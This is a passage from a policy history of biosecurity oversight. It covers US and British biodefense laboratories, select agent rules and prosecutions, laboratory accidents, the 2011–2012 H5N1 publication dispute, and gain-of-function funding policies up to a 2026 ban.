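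The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. In February 2004 George Korch, the centre's deputy director, presented its planned work, which included growing, modifying, packaging and dispersing agents. Three specialists, Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel, warned that some of these tasks could amount to developing weapons. Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty.

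The government answered that the treaty permits defensive research, that the centre would use only small quantities, and that designing a vaccine or a detector requires knowledge of the threat. Homeland Security set up a group to check its projects against the treaty, and the United States lists the centre in its annual declarations to other treaty members. The review of the risk assessment partly supports the government's answer, because the missing data on how pathogens behave were what threat characterization is supposed to supply.

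The government's answer still depends on trust, because the same experiment can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose, and secrecy hides the best evidence of purpose. The treaty has no inspectors, partly because the United States rejected a plan for inspections in 2001, and the compliance group belonged to the department it was judging. No public evidence shows that the centre broke the treaty. But if Russia or China ran a secret laboratory to study new ways of spreading disease and gave the same assurances, American officials would probably not accept them.

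### What the money bought

The spending also produced medicines that people have used. The national stockpile eventually held enough smallpox vaccine for every American, along with antibiotics and antitoxins for anthrax. Early in the programme, the NIH spent $120 million on producing a safer smallpox vaccine from a weakened virus called MVA. When mpox, a related disease, spread among Americans in 2022, the main protection was a vaccine of this type that the government had developed and stockpiled against terrorism.

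BARDA's greatest success came with COVID-19. It already had staff who knew how to buy vaccines that were still in development, and it committed up to $955 million to develop Moderna's. The Defense Department's research agency had backed Moderna's messenger-RNA technology in 2013, and NIH scientists had worked out how to stabilise the viral protein that the vaccine copies. Operation Warp Speed combined the health department's scientists with the military's contracting and logistics staff. Regulators authorised the vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Pfizer took no American development money for its vaccine, but it had a large advance order.

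Other parts of the system failed in the pandemic. For most of the previous decade, the government had spent nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget on anthrax vaccine from one company, Emergent BioSolutions, and the stockpile had far too few masks for hospitals. BARDA had also paid Emergent to keep a factory in Baltimore ready for emergencies. In 2021, workers there contaminated a batch of another company's COVID-19 vaccine, and congressional investigators later found that problems at the plant had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses.

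Politics has affected this work even though it is in a health department, just as it affected CISA even though CISA is a civilian agency. In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ended 22 of BARDA's messenger-RNA projects, worth almost $500 million.

### Porton Down and the AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain divides the laboratory work between two ministries that share a site at Porton Down in Wiltshire. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, studies chemical and biological weapons and how to protect soldiers and civilians from them. The UK Health Security Agency, which answers to the health secretary, diagnoses rare infections and tests vaccines in laboratories next door.

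The division dates from 1979, when the government moved the military's Microbiological Research Establishment to the public health service. In the 1960s and 1970s, its scientists had sprayed bacteria from a ship off the Dorset coast to study how a germ attack would spread, without telling residents. Since the transfer, a British doctor with a suspected case of anthrax has been able to call on a specialist laboratory outside the Ministry of Defence. Nobody can say whether the division has also improved British threat assessments, because the defence laboratory keeps most of them secret.

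Britain also has tighter central control over where such laboratories operate. A new high-containment laboratory there needs approval or a licence from a central body, according to a comparison of the two countries in The Scientist. Foot-and-mouth virus still escaped through a leaky drain at Pirbright in Surrey in 2007, when the agriculture ministry was both the site's regulator and a major customer of its research. The civilian laboratories at Porton have also been neglected. In 2024 the National Audit Office reported that the estimated cost of replacing them and moving the work to Essex had risen from £530 million to £3.2 billion.

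On 24 October 2026 the British government announced another body, an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* says the lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The government's description, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, lists faster development of vaccines and treatments as a second early task. A further £65 million will pay for surveillance and countermeasures against priority pathogens, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

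The lab will be an independent non-profit, outside the defence and health ministries. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*, sees this as part of a British pattern of setting up new institutions outside existing departments to study AI. Independence may help the lab hire scientists and publish their work. But OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing, model credits and model access, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. Together, these pledges could be worth twice the government's contribution. The lab would then depend heavily on companies whose products may add to the danger it studies, much as the American stockpile depended on Emergent.

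## Rules and prosecutions in research on dangerous pathogens

The spending after 2001 created more laboratories and gave more people access to dangerous pathogens. Congress required the FBI to check everyone with access. The health and agriculture departments ran the system, and at the end of 2012 more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities had approval. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI later accused of sending the anthrax letters, must have passed the check, because he kept his access for years after the check became compulsory in 2003.

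### How the select agent system works

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by telephone. He had faked a letterhead to pass off his house as a laboratory. The supplier became suspicious when Harris called to complain about slow delivery, and police found the vials unopened in his car. No law prevented a private citizen from buying plague bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. *Pathogen Security* (Morse 2015) traces the American rules on dangerous pathogens to this case. Morse worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the first version of those rules, so he is partly judging his own work.

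From 1997, laboratories had to register if they sent or received a "select agent", a pathogen or toxin on a government list. Laboratories that merely kept one did not. When the FBI asked in 2001 who held the strain of anthrax used in the letters, the CDC's list was therefore probably incomplete. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 and the Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 closed this gap. The resulting system has five steps:

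1. **The list.** The health department lists agents that could severely threaten people, considering how ill they make their victims, how they spread and whether treatments exist. The agriculture department lists threats to animals and crops, partly by the economic damage they could do. Officials review the list at least every two years, and in 2015 it had 65 entries.
2. **Registration.** A laboratory registers with one of the two departments, appoints a responsible official and opens itself to inspection.
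3. **The personal check.** The laboratory sends the FBI the fingerprints and details of each person who needs access. *Security Risk Assessments*, an official guide, describes the check as an electronic search of records. The department running the registration then grants or refuses access.
4. **Records.** The laboratory keeps an inventory and logs who enters. It needs approval before it transfers an agent and must report any theft, loss or release.
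5. **Penalties.** Knowingly holding a select agent without registration can bring five years in prison. Civil fines run up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an institution.

The PATRIOT Act also created a ten-year sentence for possessing any biological agent without a peaceful justification, whether or not it is on the list. It bars a person from select agents if he or she:

- has a conviction or faces an indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
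- is a fugitive from justice
- uses illegal drugs
- is in the country illegally
- comes from a country that the State Department considers a sponsor of terrorism, unless he or she is a permanent resident
- has a legal finding of mental incompetence or a committal to a mental institution on record
- has a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces

The age of the conviction or committal makes no difference. Under the 2002 Act, officials can also refuse anyone a police or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Applicants can appeal, but the government may rely on evidence they never see. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) supported keeping the check but recommended that appeals consider the circumstances of a case as well as factual errors.

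The inventory rules can miss a theft of bacteria. Because bacteria multiply, a thief can take a droplet, grow more elsewhere and leave every vial in place, whereas missing plutonium leaves a shortfall. According to Discover's *Study*, Vickie Sutton, an expert on biodefense policy, thought the laws were slowing research without securing the samples.

### Britain's police-led version

Britain passed its own law less than two months after the PATRIOT Act. Part 7 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* gives the main powers to the police and a minister, in practice the home secretary. A laboratory must notify the minister before it keeps or uses a listed pathogen. Police can then demand a list of everyone with access, including their addresses and nationalities, and anyone added later must wait 30 days for access unless the police allow it sooner. Officers can inspect the premises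 on two working days' notice and order better security. If security remains poor, the minister can order the laboratory to dispose of the pathogen. The maximum sentence for an offence is five years in prison. The University of Manchester's *Schedule 5 pathogens and toxins* tells staff that a counter-terrorism office must be told of any listed pathogen before it arrives.

Under Part 7, the minister can exclude a scientist only by signing an order naming that person, and must believe that national security requires it. The scientist can appeal to a special commission, which applies the tests that judges use when they review government decisions. A laboratory can also ask a magistrates' court to overturn an unreasonable security demand.

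The British law gives the police more power than the American law does, but it is more lenient about people's pasts. An old fraud conviction, for example, does not necessarily end a career in plague research. The American law is more predictable, because most applicants can tell from its categories whether they qualify.

Germany kept its older laboratory safety laws, the first from 1900, and treated bioterrorism as part of the wider problem of infectious disease. Even with this health-based approach, according to Morse, its rules cover more microbes than the American list and require the equivalent of a security clearance for work with the most dangerous ones.

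### What the rules cost research

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) tracked scientific papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after 2002, excluding reviews and other papers that the rules could not affect. For comparison, it used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

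The study found several healthy trends, including more papers, new researchers and more collaboration between institutions. The team had expected research to become concentrated in a few gatekeeper laboratories, but it did not. American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues. *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, by Grant, reported the opposite, but this conflicts with the study's own summary. Foreign co-authorship did shrink in anthrax research that involved no live, virulent bacteria. The rules are hard to blame for that decline, because they mainly restrict work with live, virulent bacteria.

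The team found two bad signs. Authors left select agent research sooner than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*, and each million dollars of American funding produced far fewer papers:

| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Implied cost per paper | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 to $333,000 | 5.7 times |
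| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 to $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | $38,000 to $59,000 | 1.5 times |

The study estimated that the cost per paper rose roughly two- to five-fold for select agents. But the cost per *Klebsiella* paper also rose, and dividing by that increase leaves a rise of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

Even those figures can't be attributed to the rules alone. The laws arrived at the same time as a large increase in biodefense funding, and a field whose budget suddenly multiplies will probably fund weaker projects and spend more on buildings. Papers also appear years after the grants that paid for them. Morse adds that the study did not allow for the rising cost of laboratory animals and of experiments on them in high containment. *Klebsiella* researchers make a poor comparison because they had neither the new money nor the high-containment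 labs. Tuberculosis would have been a better comparison, because it often needs high containment but is not a select agent.

Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's biodefense laboratory, described to Grant how the rules slowed work. She got clearance to enter a top-level laboratory in about a month in 1998, but by 2010 newcomers waited six to nine months just to enter the level 3 laboratory where they trained for the top level. The Army's own requirements, which include psychological and medical tests, caused part of the delay. Hensley had also spent nine months trying to get a sample from Germany of the virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. Casadevall and Relman (2010) argued that lists of forbidden microbes could leave a country more vulnerable by obstructing vaccine research and the sharing of samples.

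Few researchers wanted to abolish the rules, though. In one survey Morse cites, 93% agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents rated the FBI's check as the most effective part. Many feared that accidentally breaking a rule would ruin their careers.

### Butler, Kurtz and Hatfill

That fear came largely from the case of Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University. In January 2003 he reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. About 60 FBI agents came to Lubbock, but nobody found the vials. Butler signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed them, then withdrew it and said the agents had misled him.

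Prosecutors first charged Butler with 15 counts and later added 54, mostly about his contracts with drug companies. In December 2003 a jury convicted him on 47 counts. Forty-four concerned money that the university said it was owed. The other three concerned plague samples he had sent to colleagues in Tanzania without an export permit or a proper label. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials. He received a two-year sentence, and an appeals court upheld the convictions.

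The FBI had good reason to send many agents when plague might have been in the wrong hands. Butler was also convicted of real crimes, not jailed for honest record-keeping mistakes. If prosecutors went too far, it was in how deeply they pursued his finances after the biological danger had faded. Other scientists could conclude that reporting a missing vial is risky, which is bad for a system that depends on such reports.

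Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, had done much less wrong. In May 2004 he woke to find his wife dead of heart failure and called an ambulance. The emergency crew saw laboratory equipment, which he used in artworks about biotechnology, and the FBI searched the house in protective suits. Health officials found nothing dangerous, and the bacteria he kept were harmless species common in teaching laboratories. Prosecutors nevertheless charged Kurtz with mail and wire fraud because a geneticist, Robert Ferrell, had ordered bacteria for him from a supplier that sold only to institutions. Kurtz faced up to 20 years in prison over a purchase of $256. A judge dismissed the indictment in April 2008 because the alleged acts did not amount to mail or wire fraud. Ferrell had already pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

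The first search was defensible, given a sudden death in a house with Petri dishes, but prosecuting Kurtz for four years after tests had ruled out danger was not. A scientist or artist with less support might have accepted a plea deal.

Steven Hatfill, a doctor who had worked at the Army's biodefense laboratory, was never charged. In August 2002 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, publicly called him a "person of interest" in the anthrax investigation. Agents followed him, details of the case reached the press, and Louisiana State University dismissed him after the Justice Department told it not to use him on department-funded work. In 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million, without admitting fault, and then cleared him. His case is evidence against naming suspects in public, which investigators can do in any field, and not against the select agent rules, which did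 not cause any of this.

Like the cases against Butler and Kurtz, a more recent prosecution began with an alarming accusation and ended with a lesser result. In June 2025 federal prosecutors charged Yunqing Jian, a Chinese researcher at the University of Michigan, over a smuggled crop fungus that they described as a potential agroterrorism weapon. The fungus already infects wheat across the United States and is not a select agent. Jian pleaded guilty in November to smuggling and lying to investigators. A judge sentenced her to the five months she had already served, and she faced deportation.

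### The case against Bruce Ivins

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist inside the biodefense programme, sent the anthrax letters. Ivins had spent decades developing anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, and had helped the FBI analyse the letters. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

The scientific part of the case depended on rare mutations in the spores from the letters. Most colonies grown from the spores looked alike, but some differed in shape or colour because of these mutations. The FBI developed tests for four of the mutations and applied them to more than 1,000 samples from laboratories that held the strain. Eight samples had all four, and laboratory records linked all eight to a flask that Ivins kept. Many other people had access to the flask or its contents, and the FBI used conventional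 detective work to rule them out. It also pointed to long, unexplained evenings that Ivins spent in the laboratory before the mailings.

The National Research Council reviewed the science at the FBI's request. In February 2011 it reported that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. If the flask was the source, someone must have grown new spores from its contents, because the spores in the letters had a different chemical make-up. The council concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It did not examine the detective work or judge whether Ivins was guilty, so its report weakens the FBI's case but does not clear him.

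If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, the PATRIOT Act's limits on who may possess dangerous pathogens would not have stopped him. At the time, he was an American citizen with no criminal record, and he had never been committed to a mental institution. A panel of behavioural experts, which a court allowed to read his medical records, reported in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance. The Army's checks failed because nobody carried them out properly. It could have obtained the records but had not followed them up.

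The government responded with stricter rules for 13 "Tier 1" agents, including anthrax, plague and Ebola. Since 2013, laboratories holding these agents have had to assess each person's suitability before granting access, monitor those with access for signs of trouble, and hold yearly briefings on insider threats. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* explains that people not enrolled in the suitability program, such as some maintenance staff, must have an escort who is enrolled.

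This addresses the Ivins problem more directly than a search for convictions, but rare dangers are hard to predict. Suppose that one of 13,000 approved people is planning an attack, and that an assessment would catch that person 90% of the time while wrongly flagging 2% of everyone else. It would probably flag the guilty person, along with about 260 innocent people. Laboratories would then have to suspend hundreds of people or ignore most warnings. Staff may also stop seeking treatment for depression if they think they could lose their jobs for it.

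### Accidents in approved laboratories

Accidents were far more common than thefts. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories sent the programme 727 reports, none of which involved a theft. Only one of the 88 reported losses was real, a fungus sample that the FBI believed a shipping company had destroyed. The other 639 reports concerned releases, which include possible staff exposures. The absence of reported thefts may mean that the rules deterred thieves, that few people wanted to steal pathogens, or that thefts of tiny amounts went unnoticed.

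The reports also left out accidents that laboratories concealed. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a disease of cattle that also affects people, while cleaning equipment. The university did not report the infection, and the CDC learned of it only after a small campaign group, the Sunshine Project, discovered it through a public records request. The CDC then used its powers under the rules to suspend the university's select agent work, and the university paid a $1 million fine.

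In June 2014 the CDC had its own accident. Staff in its bioterrorism laboratory treated anthrax bacteria with acid, checked for growth too soon, after 24 hours, and sent the material to colleagues who worked without full protection. Plates left in an incubator for another week showed live bacteria, and dozens of staff needed monitoring or antibiotics. In July the CDC disclosed that its influenza laboratory had sent the agriculture department a mild bird flu virus contaminated with a deadly one. CDC leaders had not heard about the contamination for about six weeks. The same month, government scientists found forgotten, uninventoried vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a Maryland storeroom.

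The Army's failure was larger. In May 2015 a private laboratory found live anthrax in a sample that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, had sent out as dead. Dugway had shipped such samples for more than a decade. By July the Pentagon had traced them to 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries, and later counts were higher. Staff irradiated the spores to kill them, then tested a small portion for survivors. Investigators retested 33 batches and found live spores in 17. No one is known to have fallen ill.

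The workers at these laboratories had passed the FBI's check, and Dugway was also under the Army's stricter system, but vetting workers could not show whether a dose of radiation had killed every spore. The government still lacked good standards for proving that a sample was dead when it began requiring laboratories to record who opened each freezer. In 2017 it added rules requiring laboratories to validate their methods for killing samples and to keep certificates.

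It is impossible to say whether the system reduced accidents overall, because nobody had to report most of them before 2003, and afterwards the number of laboratories and the pressure to report both grew. The system made some accidents visible. The chief counsel to the health department's inspector general testified in 2015 that the CDC had referred 68 cases for possible penalties since 2002, that his office had found violations in 30, and that violators had paid about $2.4 million.

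### Whether vetting is worth its cost

The government can justify these rules even if the FBI's check would not catch someone like Ivins. Registration lets investigators find out who holds a strain, which they could not reliably do in 2001. Controls on transfers would stop someone like Harris, and the possession offence lets prosecutors act before an attack. Morse considers this legal basis important even though someone with microbiological training could isolate many of the listed microbes from soil or animals. The case for the rules is much stronger for smallpox, which nobody can collect that way.

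The burden is also small compared with the harm of a successful attack. If the system prevented even one repeat of the anthrax letters in several decades, it would probably justify the paperwork. But this argument works best for a short list and a quick check. It doesn't justify treating every listed microbe like smallpox or bringing prosecutions like Kurtz's.

In the latest revision of the list, which took effect in January 2025, officials removed three *Brucella* species. Scientists had long said these bacteria, which cause brucellosis, were too common in nature to justify the controls. Officials also put Nipah virus, which kills a large share of the people it infects, into Tier 1.

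Insiders remained a problem. In April 2025 the health department halted work at a National Institutes of Health high-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, saying that contract staff's conduct had damaged the lab's safety culture. Fox News, citing an unnamed source, reported that one researcher had poked a hole in another's protective equipment.

By 2026 the programme also had to deal with pathogens that could be made instead of stolen. Companies can make DNA to order, and the rules cover synthetic genetic material that could produce a listed virus. But *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that for viruses the rules cover only whole genomes. A buyer can therefore order shorter pieces of a listed virus without registering a laboratory or passing the FBI's check.

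## Government control over publishing risky biology

The select agent rules control who may hold a dangerous pathogen, but not what scientists publish about it. Anyone can copy a published method without breaking into a lab, and made-to-order DNA has made such methods easier to follow. American officials have mostly left the risks of publication to the health department and to scientists. This history is therefore an example of a government treating research as a security threat without putting a security agency in charge.

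### Classified or unrestricted

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was using American university research to build weapons. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that universities and open publication accounted for little of the technology that leaked.

Three years later President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish. If national security requires control over federally funded research of this kind at a university or laboratory, the funding agency must classify it. Otherwise the directive allows no restrictions on the work or its publication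 except those set by statute.

The rule is easy to follow, and it discourages casual secrecy because an agency that classifies a university project must handle clearances and need-to-know rules, and will probably lose most of the people who could do the work. But the exception for statutes is large because it leaves export controls in force.

After the anthrax letters, some officials wanted a category between classified and unrestricted. Suspicion that an insider had sent the letters also damaged trust in biologists, according to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism* in Issues in Science and Technology. In November 2001, President Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed that NSDD-189 still applied. Four months later, the White House told agencies to safeguard "sensitive but unclassified" information that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.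 It did not define the phrase, so scientists could not tell in advance what it covered. Congress had objected to nearly the same phrase in the 1980s.

In February 2003 the editors of several leading journals, including *Science* and *Nature*, offered a voluntary alternative to government control. They said they would change or reject a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefit to society.

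### The Fink report and the advisory board

A National Research Council committee led by Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a way to catch such work earlier. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making a microbe more lethal or a vaccine useless. About 400 American institutions already had biosafety committees to review gene-splicing research. Fink's committee wanted those committees to review these experiments too, with advice from a new national board.

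The committee opposed banning whole areas of research. It thought biologists and officials needed to talk regularly, and that rules binding only Americans would achieve little when the tools were available worldwide. Miller, in *National Academy proposes scientists self-police*, stressed that the scheme was voluntary and relied on scientists' good will. The scheme's weakness was that reviewers would judge their colleagues' projects at institutions that wanted the grants.

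The health department chartered the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in March 2004, and the government left the local reviews for later. The charter, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, defines the board's subject as research with a "legitimate scientific purpose" that someone could misuse to threaten public health or national security. The board had up to 25 voting members, mostly scientists from outside government. A representative of the intelligence agencies was among the federal officials at its first meeting (NSABB 2005), but the NIH supplied the staff.

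The board could only give advice, which the government could ignore. It had no legal power to stop a paper or an experiment. In June 2007 it proposed a system for overseeing dual-use research. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* records that the proposal still had no official response in late 2011, when two papers on bird flu reached the board.

### The bird-flu papers

By September 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had infected a few hundred people, mostly through contact with birds, and it did not spread easily from person to person. That month, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human influenza. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method.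 The NIH had helped pay for both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

In December the board voted unanimously against full publication. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board wanted the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, because it thought the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits to science and public health. In January 2012 about 40 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in this type of work, to give governments and scientists time to discuss it. The pause lasted about a year.

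The case for withholding the details rested on how bad an H5N1 pandemic could be. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal (59%). *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes virologist Peter Palese's objection that this rate was too high because it left out people with mild or unnoticed infections. Other experts thought the evidence supported the official rate. The disagreement mattered less than it seemed to, because even a rate fifty times lower, about 1.2%, would be roughly ten times the usual estimate for seasonal flu.

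Supporters of publication argued that the results would help laboratories recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that the mutations already existed in nature, though not all in one strain, so the virus might have been evolving in this direction anyway. Michael Osterholm, a public health expert on the board, doubted that the information would help much. CTV News reported that experts thought surveillance was too patchy and slow to catch such a virus in time.

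By the time the board saw the papers, the experiments were finished and Fouchier had already described his work at a conference. A reviewer at that stage can only limit how many more people learn the method. The NIH had approved the grants years earlier without asking whether the results would be safe to publish.

### The reversal

In February 2012 Fouchier gave new details at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva. The ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. According to MDedge, he also said that earlier exposure to seasonal flu protected ferrets from severe disease, and he took this as a sign that few people would become seriously ill. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH's infectious-disease institute, asked the board to meet again.

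The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports the results of that meeting, held on 29 and 30 March. The board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. It now thought the papers would not immediately help anyone misuse the virus in ways that threatened public health. It also cited new evidence that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance, but CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* notes that the board did not say what this evidence was.

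Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that the agenda "was not designed to promote a balanced reconsideration". He thought the board had postponed the problem and might soon face another dispute with Fouchier. David Relman of Stanford University, who also voted against publication, told CTV News that these concerns were legitimate.

The government accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The board had good reason to change its mind, because it had learned that the virus was less dangerous to ferrets than it had believed. But outsiders could not tell how much of the reversal came from this and how much from the evidence the board did not make public.

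### Why sharing with approved readers failed

The plan in December had been a compromise in which the journals would print shortened papers and approved researchers would receive the rest. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair said the board did not want to keep the information from people with a legitimate need for it. No one had a system for identifying those people or sending them the information.

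For a software flaw, the obvious approved reader is the manufacturer, who can fix it before anyone else hears about it. No one can fix a virus this way, and the people who might have used the bird-flu results were spread across public health laboratories, vaccine companies and universities in dozens of countries. If each reader had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 100 readers and about 63% with 1,000. A list of approved readers short enough to be safe would have left out many of the people watching for the virus.

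It would also have been hard to withhold the results from the countries where bird flu was circulating. They had supplied the virus samples that researchers elsewhere depended on, and might have stopped if they were denied the results. Indonesia had stopped sharing its samples in 2007 because it feared that it could not afford the vaccines made from them.

American law also made the compromise harder. The United States could not classify work done in a Dutch laboratory, and classification would have excluded most of the foreign scientists who needed the results. If the full papers stayed unclassified, someone might obtain the government's copies through a freedom-of-information request. Export controls exempt openly published research, so a paper restricted to chosen readers might have needed a licence for each foreign recipient. The compromise was an attempt to create the middle category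 that NSDD-189 had ruled out, and officials had no legal procedure for it. The experts at the WHO meeting also saw no quick way to set up such a system, and preferred that both papers be published in full after a delay.

### The Dutch export licence

The Netherlands did have legal power over publication. European rules require a licence to export certain sensitive technology, including know-how. The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed one to send his revised paper to *Science*, because the journal was outside the European Union. He objected that the rules exempted basic scientific research and threatened to publish without permission, but then applied under protest. The government granted the licence in late April 2012.

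Fouchier's employer challenged the requirement in court. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that the exemption did not apply because the research had a practical aim and went beyond basic science. In 2015 an appeals court set that judgment aside because Fouchier already had his licence, without settling whether the exemption applied.

The licence requirement was a stronger form of government censorship than anything the American board could impose, even though Fouchier got his licence within days. Officials decided in advance whether a scientist could send his own paper to a journal, under a law designed for equipment and weapons technology. If they had refused and he had submitted the paper anyway, he could have faced prison. But Fouchier could challenge the requirement in court, while nobody could challenge the board's advice there.

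### Rules tied to research money

On the first day of the March meeting, the US government published a policy for finding such research before it reached a journal. Agencies had to check their projects on 15 pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of result:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- helping it survive or spread
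- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct agent

If a project might produce one of these results, the agency and the researchers had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk. A companion policy in 2014 made universities responsible for finding such projects, as Fink's committee had wanted ten years earlier.

An expert committee criticised these rules in 2017. WRVO (2017) reported that the list missed some worrying research and burdened some harmless research. The policies also did not apply to scientists without government funding, and the First Amendment limited officials' power to block publication. Because the government can refuse to fund an experiment much more easily than it can forbid a paper, American policy has relied heavily on grants.

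In October 2014, after the CDC's accidents that summer, the White House paused new funding for some "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that give a microbe new or stronger abilities. The pause applied to work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals, though the NIH later exempted several projects.

The health department replaced the pause with a new review framework in December 2017. If the NIH thought proposed research might create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, it referred the proposal to a committee of department officials. By early 2022 the committee had reviewed only three projects. Either scientists rarely proposed such work or the NIH interpreted the definition narrowly.

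The NIH's handling of one grant supports the second explanation. The agency had decided that bat coronavirus research by EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit, and its partners in Wuhan did not need the special review, but it required EcoHealth to stop and report if a modified virus grew much faster than expected. In January 2023 the health department's inspector general found that the NIH had not monitored the work effectively and had received one progress report nearly two years late. The NIH said the viruses in those experiments were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have caused the pandemic, which answers the most serious accusation but doesn't explain why the agency failed to enforce its own condition.

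In May 2024 the government tried to close the gaps with a policy that combined the two systems and covered many more pathogens. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that gave his science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

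The science office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says the government had paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. It is odd that so many of the projects paused to prevent catastrophes were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually curable.

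### The 2026 ban

The replacement appeared in July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps nearly the same seven results but drops the list of pathogens. It bans federal funding for any experiment that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven results, if the experiment could also seriously harm society. Fink's committee had used a similar list to select experiments for a closer look, and had argued against banning them.

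Research that might produce a banned result can go ahead after review. The scientist and a committee at her institution weigh the risks and benefits, and a new national body then advises the funding agency. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and the national body can audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A scientist who unexpectedly gets a banned result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise or report it, she can lose her current grants and be barred from new federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

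Under the policy, a project's plan for reducing risk can also require researchers to alert a journal before they submit a paper, and it can limit how they share information in other ways. Institutions that receive federal money must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. NSDD-189 made classification the only means of control unless a statute provided another, and none of these requirements is classification. The policy cites a 2022 law on overseeing risky research as part of its authority, but does not mention NSDD-189. Agencies may therefore have gained the middle category that officials wanted after 2001 through grant conditions.

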